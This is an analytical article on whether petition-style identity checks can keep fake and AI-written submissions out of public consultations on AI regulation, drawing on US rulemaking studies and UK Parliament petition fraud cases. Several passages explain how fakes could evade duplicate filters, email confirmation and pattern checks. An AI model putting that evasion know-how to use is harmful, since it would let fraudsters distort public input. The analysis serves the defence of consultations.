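# Can the identity checks used for online petitions stop fake AI-generated submissions to consultations on AI regulation?

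## Fake voices and what a check can establish

People sign online petitions to ask a parliament, government or other body to act. In a public consultation, a public body describes a problem or plan and invites comments before a deadline. Governments now hold consultations on how to regulate artificial intelligence, and people can use language models, the software behind chatbots, to produce long, well-argued responses with almost no effort. Petition sites have long used emailed links, limits on internet addresses, puzzles meant to stop software and, in some places, identity documents to keep invented signatories out of their counts. How much these checks would help a consultation depends on what the organisers do with the responses.

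### Counting signatures, weighing arguments

Everyone who signs a petition endorses the same fixed text, so each new signature only adds one to the total. The total often matters because of a threshold above which, for example, the government must reply or a parliament considers a debate. An invented signatory counts as much towards that threshold as a real one.

Officials who run a consultation have to read the submissions. In the American procedure for making regulations, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, this is a legal duty. An agency publishes a proposed rule, opens a public file (the docket), takes comments and must consider them before it finishes the rule. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which the National Archives publishes online, requires agencies to let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments". The section doesn't require agencies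 to reply, but the Supreme Court remarked in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that lower courts had been enforcing much the same duty for decades.

Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies may pass over comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. The distinction is unclear. Levin describes two federal appeals courts that considered the same comment from a land conservancy on a tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly, and the other held that it needed no answer.

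The number of comments is not part of the test. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that agencies routinely give one answer to many identical or similar comments. It quotes the advice to commenters on Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, that "the comment process is not a vote". The Act also does not require agencies to verify commenters' identities.

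A single comment, on the other hand, can stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might no longer be cost-effective once it covered twelve states instead of twenty-three. Justice Barrett, dissenting, found only one comment in a large file that raised this objection, and she thought it was ambiguous.

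Large numbers of comments seem to have had rather little influence, at least at the EPA. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad studied organised campaigns in which many people send the same or similar text, and compared what they asked the EPA to do with the changes it then made. The comparison used five points, including which substances a rule covered and when it took effect. The requests in 19 percent of the comments matched the changes on all five points, and those in 54 percent matched on none. Even a match does not prove influence, since the agency may have had its own reasons for the changes.

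Inflating the number of comments on a docket can still benefit the people who do it. The Federalist Society's introduction to a specialist panel, *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, describes a "major disconnect" between the public, which tends to see commenting as a vote, and regulators, who value comments only for technical information. Journalists also report totals. According to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), federal dockets rarely receive 100,000 comments, and one that does can make news. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) found that reporters said a 2026 proposal on federal grants had received 500,000 comments when the true figure was about 164,000. Until September 2026, Regulations.gov accepted filers' claims about how many people they represented without checking them.

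In litigation over the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era climate rule, the Trump administration argued that the sheer number of comments made the rule a "major question", an issue on which courts expect clear authority from Congress. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2021) calls that argument untenable, given how many comments are fraudulent or come from software.

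The duty to respond under section 553 applies only to rulemaking. An agency does not have to respond to comments on a request for information, which invites comment before or without a proposed rule. This limit matters for AI policy because agencies often ask questions long before they draft anything.

### One actor, many names

A Sybil attack is one actor posing as many separate people in a system that counts or weighs people. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, and it spread through the work of John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft. Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers keep copies of one another's files. The copies give no protection if those computers are all really one machine. In his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such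 attacks are always possible "except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions".

The proof rules out several defences that a petition site might otherwise try. Without the authority, a site can tell whether two strangers are distinct only by testing them directly or by relying on participants it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A direct test must be a task that one participant could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a puzzle that takes up a computer's whole capacity. Suppose a petition site sets a puzzle that takes the slowest phone ten minutes to solve. An attacker with a thousand times the phone's computing power can solve a thousand puzzles in that time and pass as a thousand people. The site cannot make the puzzle harder without shutting out the phone's owner. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities.

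Even that limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker can reuse the same equipment. On a petition open for 180 days, the slow phone alone could solve 25,920 ten-minute puzzles.

Vouching does not stop false identities either. If a newcomer needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q false identities past the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. If the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, an attacker no stronger than the slow phone can present a different identity to each group of q participants in turn, and each group will vouch for the one it saw. No public website can arrange the conditions that Douceur lists for preventing all these attacks. Everyone would need nearly the same resources, all the testing would have to happen at once across the system, and the number of vouchers required would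 have to exceed the number of failures in the whole system.

The authority in the proof has to know that each identity belongs to a different person. A government does not meet that condition just by running a central website. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* also describes trusted certification as the only approach with the potential to eliminate these attacks completely, but notes that Douceur offered no method for making sure the certifier gives each participant exactly one identity. A carelessly run register could still give one person several identities.

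Designers also rely on outside authorities without noticing. Douceur gives the example of systems that identify a computer by its IP address, its numerical address on the internet. These systems rely on ICANN, which coordinates how those addresses are shared out but never committed to giving each person one. Douceur warned that a privacy feature then under discussion for the next version of the addressing system would further weaken the link between addresses and people.

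### Four things a check can establish

Whether an entry is genuine breaks up into four narrower matters, and a check may settle one of them while leaving the rest open:

1. The sender is human.
2. The sender counts only once.
3. The sender is real and entitled to take part.
4. The named person agreed to send this text.

Someone who signs forty times under forty invented names is human but meets none of the other conditions. A tourist who signs a petition reserved for residents is a real person who signs once and means it, but isn't entitled to sign. A falsely attributed comment, filed under a real person's name, lacks only that person's agreement, and the name and address will match any register the organisers consult. Entitlement matters less in some settings, such as American rulemaking, which is open to any interested person. GAO notes that the Act does not require commenters to disclose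 who they are, so anonymous comments are lawful.

The common checks bear on the four as follows:

- A confirmation email, with a link to click before the entry counts, is evidence of agreement if the mailbox really belongs to the named person, and it limits repeat entries only as far as mailboxes are hard to get.
- An IP check, which limits, blocks or flags entries by the internet address they come from, helps to count each sender once, though only roughly, because a household or office can share an address and one person can use several.
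- A captcha, a test on a web form meant to be easy for people and hard for software, addresses whether the sender is human and nothing else.
- An identity number helps to show that the sender is real and entitled, and to count that person once, but anybody who has got hold of the number can type it in.
- An electronic identity (eID) login, a state-recognised digital login that belongs to one verified person, addresses the same two matters more firmly, and it shows agreement only if the holder sees the text and uses the login to approve it.

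Email addresses are easy to get. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article on American rulemaking, cites a consulting firm's finding that about a third of the comments in one 2017 docket came from temporary or disposable email domains. eID logins are much harder to get in bulk, but they reveal each respondent's identity to the organisers. This is one reason for the interest in personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real person and has only one such credential from the issuer.

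### AI-written is not the same as fake

None of the four covers who or what wrote the text. A submission is AI-written if a language model produced its text. It is fake if its named sender does not exist or did not agree to send it, or if it is a repeat entry presented as coming from a new person. A submission can be one without being the other.

A comment is genuine if it communicates the views of the person whose name is on it, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. A nurse who writes to a health ministry in her own words about a diagnostic tool on her ward submits a human-written, genuine comment. So does a colleague who signs a letter drafted by their union. Companies also pay professionals for their wording, as The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* points out. If a lobbyist types one paragraph and files it under five thousand names from a marketing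 list, those comments are human-written and fake. If a tenant with shaky English tells a chatbot what worries her about the automated screening of rental applications, then reads the draft and sends it, her comment is AI-written and genuine. If an operator has a model compose five thousand different letters and signs them with invented names, the letters are AI-written and fake.

Near-duplicate grouping, software that gathers comments with almost the same wording, would pick up both the lobbyist's paragraph and the union's letter, but it would probably miss the operator's comments.

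People do confuse responses submitted by bots with responses written by AI. The UK health department attributed 76 percent of the responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping to bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) repeats this figure, and the *Guardian* described the bots as AI bots. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers, so there was no text for a language model to have written.

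A flood of AI text does not mean that the people submitting it are fake. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) gathered publicly reported cases in which AI appeared to be swamping public offices. In almost all of them, users had a model write the text and then went through the rest of the process by hand. Some cases were adversarial, such as attempts to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The study does not estimate how common any of this is, and its sample could hardly support an estimate, because it included only cases that someone had already publicly blamed on AI. It does establish that it is ordinary for a real person to decide to send text that a model wrote.

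Earlier official categories had no clear place for people who use AI to draft comments they file themselves. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described computer-generated comments as ones where software removes the need for a human both to write and to submit them. It was fair to question whether comments like that came from "interested persons". That doubt looks much weaker when a tenant asks for a draft and files it herself, because she is the interested person. A 2022 article based on the same research, published before ChatGPT came out later that year, concluded that mass, falsely attributed and computer-generated comments were not a crisis "at this time".

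### What it costs to fake a crowd

Attackers can get past most checks if they spend enough, so much depends on price. A check deters an attacker when the price of passing it (c), times the number of voices needed (n), exceeds what those voices are worth to the attacker (V):

c × n > V

Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 false signatures. A check that costs one cent per signature to pass would add $1,000, which many interest groups could easily afford, while a two-dollar check would add $200,000. This relationship resembles Douceur's finding that the number of false identities an attacker can create grows in proportion to the attacker's resources.

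The relevant measure is the work needed for each additional fake voice. If a programmer can defeat a captcha with a script, the first entry takes an afternoon and the hundred-thousandth takes almost no work. Clean-up afterwards increases the work per voice. If staff find and delete nine fakes out of ten, each one that remains has taken ten times as much work. Language models reduce it, because somebody used to have to write five thousand differently worded letters. That labour was part of c whether or not the organisers thought of it as a defence, and without it the check has to supply nearly all of c.

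Petitions and consultations also differ in n, the number of voices an attacker needs, and V, the value of getting them. If a petition has a threshold, the attacker knows how many voices to buy, and most of the value comes from reaching it. In a rulemaking, the thousandth copy of an argument has no legal weight of its own, so a crowd is valuable mainly for publicity and politics. But someone who wants to submit one piece of invented evidence under the name of a nonexistent professor needs only one voice. Hardly any check that the public would tolerate would make a single fake voice expensive enough to deter that person. An official who looks up the evidence has a better chance of stopping them.

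Identity checks also burden honest participants, who usually have less at stake than an attacker. If signing takes twenty minutes and a passport scan, many people will give up, while a well-funded attacker will spend more. An organiser therefore needs a check that is easy to pass once but very hard to pass a second time. With puzzles and email checks, the second pass takes about as much effort as the first. A register that gives each person one identity can make the second pass much harder, if its keeper is careful and people do not lend or sell their entries.

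## What regulators receive when they consult on AI

The number of fake responses an attacker needs depends on how many real people respond, which varies widely among consultations on AI. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy, and received about 10,000 comments by email. The British government consulted from December 2024 to February 2025 on whether AI companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. It received more than 11,500 responses through an online survey or by email. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs received about 25,000 comments in three weeks in early 2024 on draft guidance about AI and copyright. Copyright matters directly to illustrators, musicians and writers who fear for their income, which probably explains much of the volume in Britain and Japan. The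 White House and the British government both accepted emailed responses, which senders can sign with any name.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, is at the other end of the scale. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to companies that market AI systems. BCLP (2026), a law firm, advised clients that the draft stresses telling consumers when a company has steered a system's answers. The FTC (2026) also argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, citing Colorado's AI law as an example. The official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 comments on July 20, eleven days before the deadline. The final total was surely higher, because the agency posts comments only after processing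 them and many organisations file on the last day.

A count like this is also a poor measure of how many people the comments represent, because a joint filing and a two-sentence comment from an invented person each add one to the total. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) filed one letter on the last day together with the attorneys general of nineteen other states and the District of Columbia. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, also filed jointly. They argued that the statement would violate the First Amendment, that it went beyond the agency's powers, and that its vagueness would let officials pressure AI developers informally.

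The FTC has no legal duty to answer any of the comments, because section 553 exempts general statements of policy from the notice-and-comment procedure. BCLP says a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the agency would mostly ignore the comments but said they still mattered for the record.

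### Forty American dockets

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of what federal agencies receive on AI. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "large language model", and from the 208 results kept 40 dockets at ten agencies. Each docket was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so the selection leans towards consultations that an agency took seriously.

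The 40 dockets held 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 of them, about three quarters, because they were shorter than two pages and earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much of substance. Individuals sent 8,327 of these short comments, about four in five. The researchers also excluded 582 comments that were copies from mass comment campaigns or whose files held little readable text. That left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total, for analysis.

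Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, an average of 342 each, but that average is a poor guide to a typical docket. They give no breakdown by docket, though they did include comments from NITRD, the federal office that published the roughly 10,000 responses on the AI Action Plan. If all of those responses are in the total, the other 39 dockets share about 3,700 comments, or about 95 each. The typical docket is probably smaller still, since a few fairly large ones would raise that average.

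In a docket with 95 genuine comments, 96 fakes would be a majority. They would cost $192 at two dollars each, the example price used earlier. Outnumbering the respondents to the AI Action Plan would cost about $20,000. A company with a serious interest in the outcome could easily afford either sum, and many individuals could afford the first.

Would anybody notice the 96? Tran and colleagues' own filters give some idea. A two-sentence fake would fall to the length rule. That rule used to demand some effort from anyone who wanted to pass it, but a language model writes two pages about as easily as two lines. The filter for copies works by comparing the text of every pair of comments in a docket. If two comments are a and b characters long, and it takes d insertions and deletions of single characters to turn one into the other, their similarity is

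1 − d / (a + b)

Tran and colleagues treated pairs of letters that scored above 0.90 as near-duplicates. If both letters are 1,000 characters long, someone can replace just under 100 characters and the pair will still count as near-duplicates. In one pair that the filter caught, a skilled artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business with clients in the entertainment industry make the same complaint about OpenAI and Google in almost the same words, with the job description changed. These could well be two real people using a template. Ninety-six letters that a model composed separately would score far below 0.90, and the filter would not remove them.

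Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by the names and organisations in the files and did not test whether these people existed. They did not design either filter to find fakes, so their study cannot show how many fake comments AI dockets contain. A low number of copies would not show that there are few fakes.

### Who brings evidence

The 2,664 longer comments cite a lot of evidence. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations and classified 26,540 of them. Just over half pointed to websites, a fifth to research articles, about as many to government documents, and 6 percent to laws and court cases.

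Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they cited fewer sources than other organisations did. Tran and colleagues estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. A comment of the same length cites two or three if it comes from an individual, between six and seven if it comes from a trade association, and roughly nine if it comes from a government, university or civil society organisation. Universities cite research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. The study found little sign that comments alone let regulated companies gain control over decisions by overwhelming regulators with technical material, a risk that earlier research had warned about. Companies can also seek influence in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

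Much of the cited research was new. About 42 percent of the citations to research articles were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all these self-citations.

Officials who read these dockets therefore already have to judge unreviewed papers, often submitted by the people who wrote them. This is normal in a fast-moving field, and the study does not use peer review as a measure of quality. But the presence of these papers makes a false source harder to spot, because a reference to an unreviewed paper from an unfamiliar institute would look ordinary in an AI docket.

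### What comments change

Whether fake comments do harm depends partly on whether comments influence rules. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules on all subjects from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They first merged near-identical comments into clusters so that campaigns would not dominate the results. They then used language models to split the proposals and final rules into provisions (single requirements, such as a duty to report something), the comments into claims, and the agencies' explanations into responses. Further models matched the claims to the provisions they addressed and the responses to the comments they answered.

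About 18 percent of all comments could be linked to a response from the agency. The share of comment clusters linked to a response ranged from 27 to 87 percent across agencies. Some of that range may come from the method, since one of the matching models performed very badly at six agencies for which it had few examples. When agencies responded, they agreed with the comment 25 percent of the time, partly agreed 11 percent and disagreed 35 percent. In most of the remaining cases, they acknowledged the comment without taking a clear position.

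Agencies also borrow commenters' language. When an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 11 percent of the comments matched to that provision and put the substance of another 12 percent in its own words. When it added a new provision, the figures were 26 and 32 percent. These percentages cover only comments on provisions the agency changed or added, so the chance that any given comment ends up in a rule is much lower. In the dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare the proposed and final rules, about half of the proposed provisions went into the final rule unchanged.

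Shared wording doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, because the commenter and the agency may both have drawn on the same statute or industry standard. But the pattern looks like influence, since agencies adopted wording from 74 percent of the comments they said they agreed with and from under 3 percent of those they rejected. Human reviewers agreed with four out of five of the model's judgments that a rule had directly adopted a comment's language.

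An agency's response to a comment doesn't necessarily mean that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

All of this concerns rulemaking, but the AI Action Plan request asked for ideas before any draft existed. Nobody can therefore compare a draft with the final plan to see what the comments changed. Tran and colleagues could not measure the influence of comments in their 40 dockets either, because many of the proposals and requests have not led to a regulation.

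### Can a model pass for the public?

Spangher and colleagues also tested how closely models' feedback resembles what people submit. They gave five models from OpenAI and Meta the proposals from 558 dockets and asked how each rule should change. These were mostly small dockets, with an average of about 25 comments after merging. Another model then checked each point in the models' feedback against the points real commenters had made.

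Only 18 to 30 percent of the points each model made matched one that a real commenter had made. Far more of the models' stylistic habits and ways of framing an argument, between 65 and 82 percent, also appeared in real comments on the same docket.

Most of the unmatched points were on a topic that people had raised but made an argument that nobody had made. They may still have been good points, since the benchmark does not measure whether an argument is correct. The machine-written feedback was notably bland. Of the points from one model, GPT-5 mini, 86 percent were recommendations to modify the proposal, compared with 44 percent of the human points, and 5 percent were outright opposition, compared with 30 percent. Sixty percent of the model's points were about procedure, and fewer than 1 percent drew on experience, compared with about 6 percent of the human points.

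The benchmark offers little support for the idea that officials could recognise fake comments by their dullness. Spangher and colleagues asked the models for general feedback, whereas somebody running a fake campaign would tell the model which side to take and which points to make. Asking a model to write as, for example, a labour union changed its stance but did little to bring its arguments closer to those of real unions. Supplying facts from other comments helped more, raising the share of GPT-5's points that matched a human one from 18 to 25 percent. An operator with a lobbyist's briefing note could supply much better material. The models tested are also well behind those available at the end of 2026, so the gap between AI and human comments may have narrowed since.

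The result matters more for honest users. The tenant who asks a chatbot to draft her comment may get one about implementation timelines rather than her experience of being turned down for flats. Her comment would still be genuine, but the agency would learn less from it. If many people accept such drafts, their comments will resemble one another without any fraud, which is a good reason not to treat bland AI prose as a sign of a fake sender.

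### Does it matter how many there are?

One argument for worrying less about fakes is that agencies look for information and legal arguments, so a thousand invented supporters who say nothing new add nothing. This fits a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, in which 115 former EPA regulators valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. It also fits Prasad's finding that mass campaigns rarely got what they asked for from the EPA. On this view, an agency could receive 96 fakes alongside 95 real comments, take the useful points from both and end up with the same rule.

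This is mostly right about American rulemaking, but the research is not unanimous. Tran and colleagues also summarise work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have more influence. If so, a fake comment from an invented company would have more influence than one from an invented citizen. Governments also count submissions, which the argument assumes they don't.

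The British copyright consultation is the clearest example. In December 2025 the government reported that 88 percent of respondents to its online survey wanted AI companies to need a licence in all cases, while 3 percent supported the option the government had preferred. Newspapers repeated the 3 percent figure. There is no reason to think that fake submissions produced this result, which is about what one would expect when many working artists reply. But once a government publishes percentages, every response affects them, including those that contain no argument.

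How many fakes it takes to shift a percentage is simple to work out. Suppose N people answer, a share p of them support an option, and an attacker wants the published share to be q. If every fake supports the option, the attacker needs

x = N(q − p) / (1 − q)

If a consultation has 10,000 answers and 3 percent support a proposal, raising support to 10 percent takes about 780 fake supportive answers, and raising it to half takes 9,400. In a docket with 95 comments, going from 20 percent to half takes 57. Large consultations are therefore fairly well protected against a complete reversal, but much less protected against a modest shift that turns very low support into a respectable minority. Multiple-choice questions make the attack easier because the operator doesn't have to generate text, as the bots in the British vaping consultation showed.

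Totals cause a similar problem when reporters repeat them, as they did with the inflated figures on Regulations.gov. The reported totals may not affect what the agency's lawyers write, but they can affect what a minister or member of Congress believes the public wants. AI policy at this early stage depends heavily on such beliefs.

Fake comments also take time to read. If an official spends three minutes on each comment, 10,000 comments take 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks for one person. Another 5,000 fakes would add about six weeks. The extra reading hardly matters in a small docket, since 96 more letters take less than five hours. In large dockets, officials can't save time by grouping near-duplicates when a model has worded the letters differently.

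At least seven federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues, who worry that a summarising tool could reduce a hundred thousand comments to the same procedural points that models tend to produce when writing them. If a summary ranks themes by how many comments mention them, a few hundred fakes could also push a theme up the list that officials see first, even at an agency that ignores totals.

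The most serious objection is that comments can contain false evidence, which can mislead an agency even if it weighs substance rather than volume. Suppose a comment reports that an auditing rule in another country cost small firms $40,000 each, and cites a paper that does not exist. The comment is specific and relevant and appears well documented, which is what regulators say they want. If the agency believes it, a false number may enter the analysis behind the rule, and if the agency overlooks it, somebody may later argue in court that it failed to answer a significant comment. Language models do invent sources. In 2023, a federal judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

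An identity check would do little about this, because the lawyers were real people who had filed under their own names. A genuine commenter who trusts a chatbot's references can unintentionally mislead an agency as badly as a fraudster can.

Checking the references is more promising, and Tran and colleagues' method suggests how an agency might start. To classify the research that commenters cited, they looked up references automatically in large public indexes of academic work. They reviewed 161 of these lookups by hand and found that 141 had returned the right record. An agency could run the same kind of search on every comment it receives, whoever sent it. But because about one lookup in eight went wrong, a failed search would not prove that a reference was invented, and somebody would have to follow up the failures. Even a successful search shows only that the paper exists. A person or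 a good model would still have to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

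## Confirmation emails and pattern checks: UK Parliament petitions

The UK Parliament's petitions site asks people for little more information than email consultations do, yet several of its petitions have collected millions of signatures. It guards against fake signatures with a confirmation email and with checks by software and staff for suspicious patterns.

### From the form to the count

To sign a petition, a visitor ticks a box declaring that they are a British citizen or UK resident, then enters their name, email address and the country they are in. Anyone in the UK also gives a postcode. The site also records the visitor's IP address, according to the House of Commons' *Privacy notice* (2025). The site then emails them a link, and the signature counts once somebody opens it. Staff can still remove the signature later.

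UK Parliament's *How petitions work* limits each person to one signature per petition, but the site has no direct way to enforce this. In 2019 it allowed two signatures per email address, because many people share an account with a partner. Full Fact's *Is it possible to repeatedly sign a parliamentary petition* (2019) tested the site by trying to sign three times from one address, using a different false name each time. The site accepted the first two signatures and refused the third. Another visitor complained, in UK Parliament's *Tighten Security of Government Petitions To Prevent Use of False Identities*, that the site had accepted the name Basil Brush, a fox puppet from children's television, with the postcode of Buckingham Palace.

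The emailed link makes it hard to use someone else's email address. The BBC's *Why bots probably aren't gaming the 'Cancel Brexit' petition* explains that an attacker with a stolen list of addresses would still have to get into each mailbox to open the link. But an attacker can use their own email address and enter someone else's name. Barrister Blogger's *Are you committing a crime if you sign a Parliamentary Petition* (2019) describes a pro-Brexit campaigner who said he had signed a petition as Jean-Claude Juncker, Donald Tusk and Michel Barnier, three of the EU's most senior figures at the time.

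New email addresses are also easy to get, and a script can create temporary ones. Anyone who owns a web domain can receive mail sent to any address at that domain in a single inbox, as a petitioner explained on the UK Parliament site when asking for captchas. In *Automated bots bombard EU referendum petition with fake signatures*, the security writer Cluley pointed out that a script could supply a throwaway address and "click" the confirmation link seconds later. He thought this took no great effort in 2016, and a language model can now write such a script in minutes.

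White (2016) explains in *Scaling the Petitions service following the EU Referendum* why the site did not add a stronger check. White was chief technology officer of Unboxed, the company that ran the site for Parliament. Most visitors used phones, and he considered captchas slow, bad for privacy and difficult for some disabled people. He ruled out official identifiers such as National Insurance numbers because any UK resident can sign, and so can British citizens anywhere in the world.

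His team looked for patterns instead. They kept a list of disposable email domains and searched for new ones, looked for large numbers of signatures from one IP address, and compared the number of signatures from each parliamentary constituency with the number they expected. The constituency comparison exposed a batch of fake signatures supposedly from Bracknell, a town west of London.

A careful attacker could avoid all three checks. About 90 percent of the site's emails went to large providers such as Google, Apple and Microsoft, and White generally trusted those accounts because the providers have their own defences against abuse. These may well keep out scripts, but one person can still hold several ordinary accounts. If an attacker spread 5,000 fakes evenly over the UK's 650 constituencies, the roughly eight in each would hardly stand out. The attacker could get round the remaining check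 by using many IP addresses.

### Why pad a petition?

The government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and the Petitions Committee, a group of MPs, considers those that get 100,000 for debate. According to UK Parliament, petitions that reach 100,000 are "almost always debated". A campaign with 99,000 signatures needs only 1,000 more to have a good chance of a debate.

The reward for reaching 100,000 signatures is modest, however. MPs usually debate petitions in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the subject. There is no higher threshold, so a petition with three million signatures gains only publicity from another 77,000.

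People also add fake signatures to petitions they oppose. In 2019 the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer encouraged her followers to sign an anti-Brexit petition under any name they liked. Barrister Blogger thought the obvious purpose was to let people dismiss the total as untrustworthy, however large it grew. Doing this takes very few signatures, and it works better if the fakes are discovered. Removing them protects the count, but news of the removal may still lead people to distrust it. A Commons spokesperson told Full Fact that the Committee can also consider evidence of fraud when it decides whether to act on a petition, which gives opponents another reason to add fakes.

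### What officials found

In November 2015, officials removed 6,208 signatures from a petition for a vote of no confidence in the prime minister, David Cameron, leaving more than 188,000. A Commons spokeswoman said each deleted signature had matched more than one of the criteria for fraud (Dathan, 2015, *Government officials remove more than 6,000 names from petition*).

A much larger case followed the Brexit vote in June 2016, when a petition for a second referendum passed three million signatures within days. Users of the message board 4chan said they had written scripts to sign it automatically. More than 39,000 signatures were listed as coming from Vatican City, which has about 800 inhabitants, and nearly 24,000 from North Korea. According to City AM's *Petition signatures quickly removed after fraud investigation*, the Committee confirmed that 77,000 signatures had been removed two and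 a half hours after its chair announced action against the fakes. That was about 2.5 percent of the total.

Gorey (2016) suggested in *77,000 fake signatures removed from Brexit referendum petition* that the signatories had disguised their IP addresses. A simpler explanation is that they chose an implausible country on the form. White's account fits this explanation better, since his team identified about 30,000 of the supposed Vatican signatures by their disposable domains and shared IP addresses. The two countries had about 63,000 signatures between them, so most of the 77,000 were probably fakes that nobody had tried to hide. The Committee said that the site "has not been hacked", which is in a sense worrying, because the scripts had simply filled in the form and passed the email check.

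The petition that Hartley-Brewer had in mind asked the government to revoke Article 50, the formal notice that Britain was leaving the EU. It finished with 6,103,056 signatures, the most of any petition on repetition.me's *Have your say on government e-petitions*, a site that tracks them. Three security specialists told the BBC in 2019 that the email check would deter bots. It probably did make an attack harder, but the same check had been in place in 2016.

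Officials defended the Article 50 total with two figures. Helen Jones, who chaired the Committee, told the Commons that 96 percent of the signatures came from the UK (Parallel Parliament, *Points of Order Debate*, 2019). This is weak evidence, because British citizens abroad may sign and anyone faking signatures who had learned from the Vatican episode would claim to be in Britain. A Commons spokesperson also told Full Fact that signatures sharing an email address made up around 1 percent of the total, and that this was normal. That figure doesn't include people who signed more than once using different email addresses.

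The dispute over *Call a General Election*, a petition that opened in November 2024, began when social media users misread the site's data. The data listed each MP beside the number of signatures from that MP's constituency, as a Commons spokesperson confirmed for Full Fact's *General election petition data doesn’t show it’s been signed with MPs’ names* (2024). Posts claimed instead that people had signed thousands of times with MPs' names, including 584 times as the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Somebody may still have signed as Starmer, but outsiders can't tell because the site never publishes signatories' names.

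The Independent reported that when MPs debated the petition in January 2025, the Labour MP Yasmin Qureshi blamed part of its growth on misinformation and foreign interference. A British voter who signs because of a false story is still a genuine signatory, unlike a foreign campaigner who claims to live in Leeds. The petition closed with 3,084,714 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *Call a General Election*. The government refused an early election. Parallel Parliament's *General Election* (2025) records the Committee's chair, Jamie Stone, describing petitions as a form of advocacy that cannot replace representative democracy.

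### The fakes that remain

The number of signatures removed shows how many fakes officials caught. To work out how many they missed, one would also need to know what share they catch. If they remove R fakes and catch a share d of all fakes, the number left in the total is

R(1 − d) / d

If the checks removed 77,000 fake signatures (R) from the 2016 petition, a catch rate (d) of 90 percent would mean about 8,600 fakes remained. A rate of 50 percent would leave another 77,000, and a rate of 10 percent would leave 693,000. The published figures are compatible with all three. A petition with no removals might be clean, or its attackers might have been more careful. Officials could estimate d by planting a few hundred fakes of different kinds and counting how many survive, but the estimate would hold only for attacks like those they tested.

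Committee officials seem to be cautious about deleting real people's signatures. Mark Avery, who was campaigning to ban driven grouse shooting, wrote to the Committee when bots repeatedly added signatures to his petition and officials removed them. An official replied that they removed signatures only when they were sure the signatures were not genuine. The official added that many people had asked after the referendum petition whether their signatures had been removed by mistake, and in every case the signature was still there. This caution is reassuring about wrongful deletion, but it also means that doubtful signatures stay in the count.

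Officials won't describe their methods in detail, since an attacker who knew the limit for one IP address could stay just below it. They also don't tell people when a fake has failed. According to the reply to the rejected petition *Make petitions online require identifying security to stop petition corruption*, a fraudster ideally "would never realise that they have failed". An on-screen thank-you message is therefore poor evidence that a signature lasted, and the one in Basil Brush's name may have been removed later.

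This secrecy is limited because the running total is public. Avery could see his petition's count "yoyoing up and down", and someone who added 2,000 signatures to a quiet petition could watch the count to learn which batches were kept. They would learn very little this way on a petition gaining 140,000 signatures an hour, as the referendum petition did at its peak. Secrecy also prevents people who distrust a total from checking the officials' work.

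Several petitioners have asked for more openness or stricter checks. The UK Parliament petition *JSON data on gov. petitions should show ip address & user agent* asked the site to publish each signatory's IP address so that outsiders could look for bots. Officials replied that this would breach data protection law. Attackers would also have learned a good deal from the published data about which entries survived the checks.

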